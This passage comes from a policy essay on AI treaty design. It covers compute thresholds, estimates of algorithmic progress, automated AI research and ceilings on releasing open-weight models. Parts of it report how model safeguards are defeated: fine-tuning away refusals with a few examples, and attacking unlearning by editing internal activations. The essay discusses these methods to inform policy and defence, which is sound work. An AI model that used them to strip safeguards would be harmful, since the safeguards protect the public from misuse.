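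Each of these trends is based on only a few models, and the estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give some support to the higher estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year.

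Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped write *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He first blamed two inefficient models for the high result, but withdrew that claim when the author removed them and still got 16 and 44. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the two then forecast how much less compute would be needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. The author expected a factor of 20 and Shah about 13. Shah also agreed that a factor of three is too low for this kind of progress.

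MIRI's overall guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200. The guess in Epoch AI's essay is a factor of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, though the essay says the answer might change from one day to the next.

### Catching up with a model and building a better one

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out post-training, which has contributed a great deal since 2023. MIRI's method includes the benefits of both post-training and longer inference, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is compute shifted to inference. Newer models may also score well because their developers prepared for the tests.

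Distillation probably explains more of the gap. The usual estimates include the computation used to train the student model but not the computation used for its teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while MIRI kept them because anyone trying to catch up can use them.

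For a treaty, the right estimate depends on the danger. If governments fear that more people will get hacking abilities that the best models already have, MIRI's catch-up rate is the relevant one, because developers can distill those abilities by training smaller models on the best models' outputs. They cannot do the same for superintelligence, because none exists to learn from. As Epoch AI points out, if the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with much less compute but cannot produce better ones with another 10^25 FLOP. The lower estimates are therefore a better guide to how soon someone could build a superintelligence below the limit, though they were not designed to predict that either.

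### How long a fixed limit lasts

The time it takes for the required computation to fall by a given factor is:

years = log(total fall) / log(fall per year)

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP when governments sign the treaty. The third column gives the time until a year of training on an unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would be enough to reach that capability. The last column gives the time until the capability needs only 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

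| Fall per year | Source of the estimate | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Years until it needs 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's guess | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.4 | 1.1 |

On any of these estimates, a small unregistered cluster would be enough for an illegal run long before the compute needed for that run fell to the approval threshold.

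The last column also applies to the treaties proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, whose prohibition and licensing thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. A high limit erodes as fast as a low one, but it has the advantage that inspectors start with much larger sites to look for.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would last longer if a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP at signing. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, the model would come within the limit after 4.2 years. After 8.4 years it would need only 10^22 FLOP, and a developer could train it without approval. If the compute needed fell by a factor of ten each year, the model would reach those two points after two and four years.

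Enforcement would also become more expensive at sites that inspectors already know about. Each chip would be as easy to monitor as before, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that more and more owners would have enough chips to break the agreement.

### Whether progress needs large training runs

All these estimates come from years when companies were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. If new methods work best in large runs, a limit on run size would also slow algorithmic progress.

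Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models without particular algorithmic improvements to measure how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half. Because their effects overlapped, the improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 given by multiplying their separate effects.

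The main exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 to reach a higher one. The researchers extended this trend to typical leading models of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage. They attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both gains increase with the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than computer hardware did.

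Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restrictions on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. New methods might also become harder to find, because an important one can look unimpressive in a small test. A team at the University of Chicago similarly reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and confirm.

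The compute needed for a given capability may fall much more slowly for small training runs than for frontier ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach's team that it falls by a factor of 1.5 a year for small pre-training runs and 2.5 a year at the frontier. At the slower rate, a fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take about eleven years.

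That is probably too optimistic for a treaty. A run of 10^24 FLOP is not small, and developers would keep every method that already works at that size. They would lose only the further gains from training at a larger scale. The experiments also used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for leading models are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

Better data might also keep progress going. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's essay argues that the two models' designs are too similar to explain such a difference, and that better data probably accounts for much of it. Capabilities also kept improving during a recent year in which training runs grew little. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or the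 reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

A treaty would probably eventually slow the rate at which small models catch up with large ones, because nobody could legally train stronger large models for the small ones to learn from. Developers could still distil the models that existed at signing into smaller ones, so the slowdown would come too late to keep today's best abilities from spreading.

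### AI systems that do the research

The treaties would still allow data centres to run existing models, some of which can do AI research. Based on the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could run about 50 million agents if they were all H100s. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods used to make AI, and the better systems then improve those methods further. If that loop were strong enough, AI could become extremely powerful without more hardware, and a limit on training runs might do little to stop it.

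Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be. In a simplified version of their model, progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers if:

a × b × c > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage increase in one thing that follows from a 1% increase in another:

- a is the long-run increase in the efficiency of training methods from more research effort
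- b is the increase in effective research effort from more capable AI
- c is the increase in AI capability from more efficient methods

If the product is below 1, each round of improvement contributes less than the last and progress gradually slows. They calculate that the product reaches 1 when each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which implies a product of about 0.6. They call this calculation rough and say that the effect has been getting stronger.

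In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

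AI agents did less well in an independent test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Such reports are hard to turn into a rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing AI companies use to run models for research. AI may also speed up research only where a computer can easily check the answer. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves half its possible efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer could only double that efficiency. Progress would then come in spurts and slow whenever researchers reached a part that AI could not improve.

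Experiments are another obstacle because a high training limit would still allow many useful ones, though it would stop researchers from testing ideas in the largest runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. The MIRI draft is stricter because it requires approval for any experiment above 10^22 FLOP.

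An Epoch AI essay argues that the need for computation makes runaway progress less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A capability that needed 10^27 FLOP at the start of that year would need 10^22 at the end, which would defeat every limit proposed so far.

### Lowering the limit every year

The simplest response is to lower the limit as quickly as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. With a factor of ten each year, it would have to fall to 10^21 FLOP over the same period.

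Each reduction in the limit would prohibit more harmless work. MIRI estimates that a run at its present limit would cost a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, which many students and small companies could afford. A ban on runs of that size would also be almost impossible to verify, because one H100 at 40% of its peak speed could finish such a run in under ten months.

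Starting with a high limit could delay the point at which inspectors struggle to detect violations, but not for long. If the limit started at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold each year, it would take about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly the smallest year-long run that satellites might expose. If it fell 60-fold each year, it would take seven months. After that, inspectors would depend mainly on chip records and informants.

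Negotiators would also need to agree on how fast to lower the limit, and the published estimates are too uncertain to set a rate in advance. They could instead measure progress while the treaty was in force. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but it also gave false positives in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. That error rate would be acceptable for deciding when inspectors should investigate, but a government that wanted to keep training could easily dispute a decision to lower the limit on the same evidence. The method would also work less well under a treaty because developers would release fewer new models.

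### Slowing the research

A research ban would target the cause of the fall in required compute. If it slowed the yearly fall from a factor of ten to a factor of three, a hundredfold fall would take 4.2 years instead of two. If it slowed the yearly fall from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, a hundredfold fall would take eleven years instead of 4.2. Even a partly effective ban could therefore be valuable.

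The ban on researchers would restrict scientific freedom and deprive everyone of cheaper AI. Inspectors could not check compliance with much confidence, though Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that chip inspections would help. If researchers need large experiments to discover an important new method, inspectors who control large clusters also control part of the research.

This would help less against improvements in training data, which people can make on ordinary computers, often for legitimate reasons. AI systems that do research would also be difficult to police, because inspectors would need to know what a permitted model was working on. A data centre that writes software for customers may run the same model on the same chips as one that looks for better training methods. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the model's work or rely on a trusted program to do it,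 and either would be much more intrusive than checking for training.

### Buying a few years

Governments could instead accept that the limit will eventually stop working and use the agreement only to delay dangerous capabilities. This is the easiest course to verify, because inspectors would enforce only the original limit and would not have to inspect ever smaller clusters. However, governments would pay for inspections and give up useful models for a temporary benefit. When the agreement ended, they might also still have their chips, along with better methods for using them.

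If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, each tenfold margin between the limit and the size of a dangerous run lasts about two years. The margin lasts one year if the compute falls tenfold a year, and seven months if it falls 60-fold. Nobody knows the rate or the size of a dangerous run, so governments could not promise that a treaty would work for a particular number of years. They would have to measure progress regularly and start preparing for the end of the agreement as soon as it took effect.

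Two years might be enough for software companies to find and repair many of the flaws that AI can exploit. But Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A hundredfold margin would last twenty years only if the compute needed for a given capability fell by no more than about a fifth each year. The lowest of the main estimates, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that it falls by two-thirds each year.

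## How a ceiling on released capability changes the calculation

A treaty on training can delay stronger models, but it cannot take back the ones developers have already published. The remaining risk is therefore at least the risk from the strongest public model. Reducing the harm people do with that model requires measures other than limits on future training, such as better defences.

A release ceiling would bar developers from publishing the weights of models above a set level of capability. Inspectors would then have to watch only the few companies able to train such models, instead of everyone who might run one.

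### How delay raises the floor

Suppose governments open talks in January 2027 and a treaty takes effect in July 2028. If open models still trail closed ones by five months, the public will permanently have access to models roughly as capable as the closed models of February 2028. If a ceiling had applied from the first day of the talks, the public would have only models as capable as the closed ones of August 2026. Each month of negotiation without a ceiling adds a month of progress to what anyone can run unmonitored.

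Announcing a future ceiling could make this worse, because a company that expects to lose the right to publish a model has a reason to publish it early. If companies published their best closed models just before the deadline, the five-month lag would disappear and the floor would immediately rise by another five months. The Soviet Union similarly tested several large devices before the 1974 limit took effect.

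China provided a partial test on 16 October 2026, when its Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for the core technology of the most advanced AI models, including their weights. Models already public would be exempt. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this gives companies an incentive to rush out new ones before the rule is final.

The early evidence is mixed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open release by 22 October, according to a state-media affiliate cited in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026). But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the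 offensive hacking abilities of their new models. Companies that need the ministry's goodwill may be more cautious than those facing a treaty that might never pass.

The ministry also made exporters register covered technology from the day it announced the draft. Treaty negotiators could go further and, on the day they announce talks, freeze the release of any model more capable than the best public one.

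### Four ways to set a ceiling

| Design | What the developer must not do | Who could check | What one violation could make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Publish any model trained after the date | Anyone with a register of older models | Any newer model, however capable |
| Compute limit | Publish a model trained with more than a stated amount of computation | Inspectors at data centres | A model larger than the treaty intended |
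| Capability test | Publish a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities | Testing institutes | A model known or suspected to be dangerous |
| Security duty | Let anyone steal a closed model above the ceiling | The developer's own government, and rivals only in part | The most capable model in existence |

Inspectors could detect a public release within hours, but that would be too late. Punishment might deter a company with executives and assets to lose, but it might not deter one employee who copies the weights and publishes them anonymously.

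**A cut-off date**, after which no new models could be released, is the simplest rule to check. For every model public on that date, the parties could record a digital fingerprint, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Any published model without a registered fingerprint would need an explanation. Many would have an innocent one, because fine-tuning an old model changes its fingerprint, and inspectors would have to compare parameters to establish which model it came from. Because the rule would prohibit new translation models as firmly as new hacking models, governments would face growing pressure to grant exceptions.

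Inspectors could enforce a compute limit on released models using the records they already collect to enforce the limit on training. The release limit would share the training limit's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to better training methods and distillation.

China's draft shows how hard it is to choose a measure of size. According to ChinaTalk, a model needs a licence if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The largest Chinese runs had used only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so no released Chinese model met the first test in October. Four had at least 2 trillion parameters, but a company could avoid that test by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

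A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would fit in the memory of sixteen H100s, while the larger Kimi K3 would not. A treaty that capped models at that size would restrict the ones that are hardest to run on unregistered hardware and exempt many that fit on sixteen H100s.

A capability test would measure the danger more directly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends testing models against specific threats and then releasing them in tiers, with national AI safety institutes developing the thresholds and methods. The institutes could fingerprint the file they tested so the developer could not publish a different one.

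Testers would have to remove the model's refusals and train it to do harm to judge what an attacker could turn it into. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before release. Further fine-tuning or longer reasoning can bring out abilities that the testers missed. If tests miss 5% of dangerous models and developers submit twenty dangerous models over several years, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

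If testers compare each new model only with those already public, every release raises the capability allowed in the next one. A treaty would need a fixed ceiling to prevent this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Publishing gpt-oss still seemed to add little danger, because open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

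A fixed ceiling would sometimes lead to the wrong release decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can put the other to use faster.

**A security duty** is necessary because theft could otherwise defeat any limit on publication. A thief could copy an 8-bit version of a trillion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A developer can slow the theft by restricting how much data its servers send out, and can encrypt the weights so that they run only on its own chips.

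Rival states would find these precautions awkward to verify, because the most likely thief is a rival government, and its inspectors would be asking to see how the weights are protected. Each country would probably have to certify its own companies and share little more than the results of security tests. A theft might also go unnoticed, since copying the weights leaves the original file in place. A government that stole a model would have a strong reason to hide the theft and run the model on undeclared chips.

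Someone can also obtain many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of US models, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). A useful security duty would therefore have to cover customers who collect answers in bulk as well as burglars and hackers.

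### Weights that resist harmful modification

Governments could allow more capable releases if nobody could adapt them for harm. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. Others try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model ("unlearning"), or train the model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove its safeguards. The most ambitious aim is to make removing a safeguard take about as much work as training the model again.

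Nobody has reliably removed dangerous knowledge from a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has hidden such knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Attackers have also defeated unlearning by editing particular patterns in a model's internal activity. Even a model that lacked the knowledge could use it if a user pasted it into a prompt.

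Some models have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that an attack of this length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The MIRI draft would leave fine-tuning that costs less than about $10,000 unreported, so a safeguard meant to work under that treaty should cost an attacker at least that much to remove.

It is also hard to know which defence works best, because researchers choose different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to provide a common standard by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of attack. For now, a treaty should not allow a more capable release on the basis of a developer's claim that the model resists modification.

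Leaving dangerous data out of training may still be worthwhile. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks was a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Testers would have to check how quickly further training could restore the missing skills.

### MIRI's condition after GPT-6 Astra

The MIRI draft depends on governments acting before anyone trains a model capable of catastrophe. Otherwise, Scher and colleagues would also want controls on inference. By the autumn of 2026, it was doubtful that governments could still act in time. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's 2025 definition of that level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic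 treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

These are the companies' own judgements, and they do not prove that either model would cause a catastrophe. If "catastrophe" means a threat to human survival, Scher and colleagues' main concern, their condition may still hold. A government that would count a long national power failure or an engineered epidemic as a catastrophe should assume the condition has failed or soon will.

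A treaty still need not police every small computer. Neither model has open weights, so ordinary users can reach them only through servers that the companies or their partners control. Most of those servers are in large data centres, which a threshold agreement would register anyway. A treaty can tolerate unmonitored inference as long as no comparably dangerous model can run on unmonitored chips. The deadline therefore moves from the day such a model is first trained to the day somebody publishes, steals or reproduces one.

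A limit on training would not be enough by itself to meet that deadline. A limit of 10^24 FLOP might delay new rivals to Astra, but it would not stop a company from publishing a larger model it had trained before the treaty. A company barred from training a successor might even publish an old flagship to keep its users.

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would offer less protection, because the largest Chinese runs so far have used about a fiftieth of that. Developers of open models could catch up with Astra legally. A treaty with a higher training limit therefore depends more on a ceiling on released capability.

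If open models keep trailing the frontier by as much as they have recently, one could match Astra by April 2027, long before anyone could negotiate a treaty. However, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open models. The Chinese government and a handful of companies could therefore push that date back without a treaty by delaying releases.

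If a comparable model did become public, the agreement could still help prevent something worse. But governments would have to accept the attacks the model made possible, defend against them, or start inspecting small computing sites.

### Release policies at the end of 2026

The Chinese government has not yet decided how far to restrict open models. In July 2026 it discussed limits on the most advanced ones with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. Officials also talked about making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal AI technology.

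The Commerce Ministry says its October proposal would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In ChinaTalk's view, the ministry also wants to protect Chinese intellectual property. The proposal may have little effect on open releases, because exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that, as of 20 November, registration was compulsory but the ministry had not decided which technologies and activities the rules would cover.

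Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish model weights. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won them trust and users around the world but cost them revenue. By April, Alibaba was already keeping its best model closed, apparently for business reasons, so its decision to withhold the latest weights may have little to do with the new rules. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but first warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

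American policy has been close to the opposite of a release ceiling. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic added safeguards. Yet the government exempts American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

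The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier American attempt to control weights, used the same 10^26 FLOP figure as China's draft. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new law could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway.

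Western developers of open models have also been selective about what they release. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. The French company Mistral kept Mistral Medium 3 closed, then published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

### The case against a ceiling

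Some critics think a ceiling would restrict the wrong thing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used ten examples to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, however, OpenAI can screen what customers submit or withdraw the service. The experiment is a good reason for a treaty to cover fine-tuning services too.

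A ceiling might also hinder defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* asks whether access controls restrain the most dangerous people. A government with its own models loses little when a company withholds its weights, while a hospital's security team might lose a tool it could afford. Companies can give trusted defenders access to closed models, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. But they tend to choose large organisations in friendly countries, so such access would address the problem only if a treaty guaranteed it more widely.

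The strongest objection to a ceiling is that it would increase dependence on a few suppliers. In June 2026, a single American order cut off Anthropic's customers around the world from two of its models. No government could have switched off an open model running on the customers' own machines. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* describes how start-ups and research institutions have come to rely on Chinese open models as an alternative to American products. Under a ceiling, anyone who needed a more capable model than it allowed would have to buy it from a few companies, which would add to the concentration of power that critics of a training limit already fear.

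Supporters can reply that models below the ceiling would remain free to download and would be good enough for many businesses. A treaty could also let several countries host encrypted copies of more capable models in monitored data centres, so that no single government could cut everyone off. However, keeping copies in more places would give thieves more opportunities to steal the weights.

A ceiling would also hinder researchers, who need a model's weights to study its internal workings or test whether its safeguards survive modification. But they could get access without the weights being published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open models, and most developers of open-weight models already keep their training code and data private. Safety institutes could let outside researchers examine the most capable models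 under supervision.

Those researchers would still need permission from the companies or governments whose claims they wanted to check. If negotiators set the ceiling at the level of the best open models of late 2026, researchers would lose very little at first. They would lose more if closed models kept improving, because the systems independent researchers studied would fall further behind the ones people were using.
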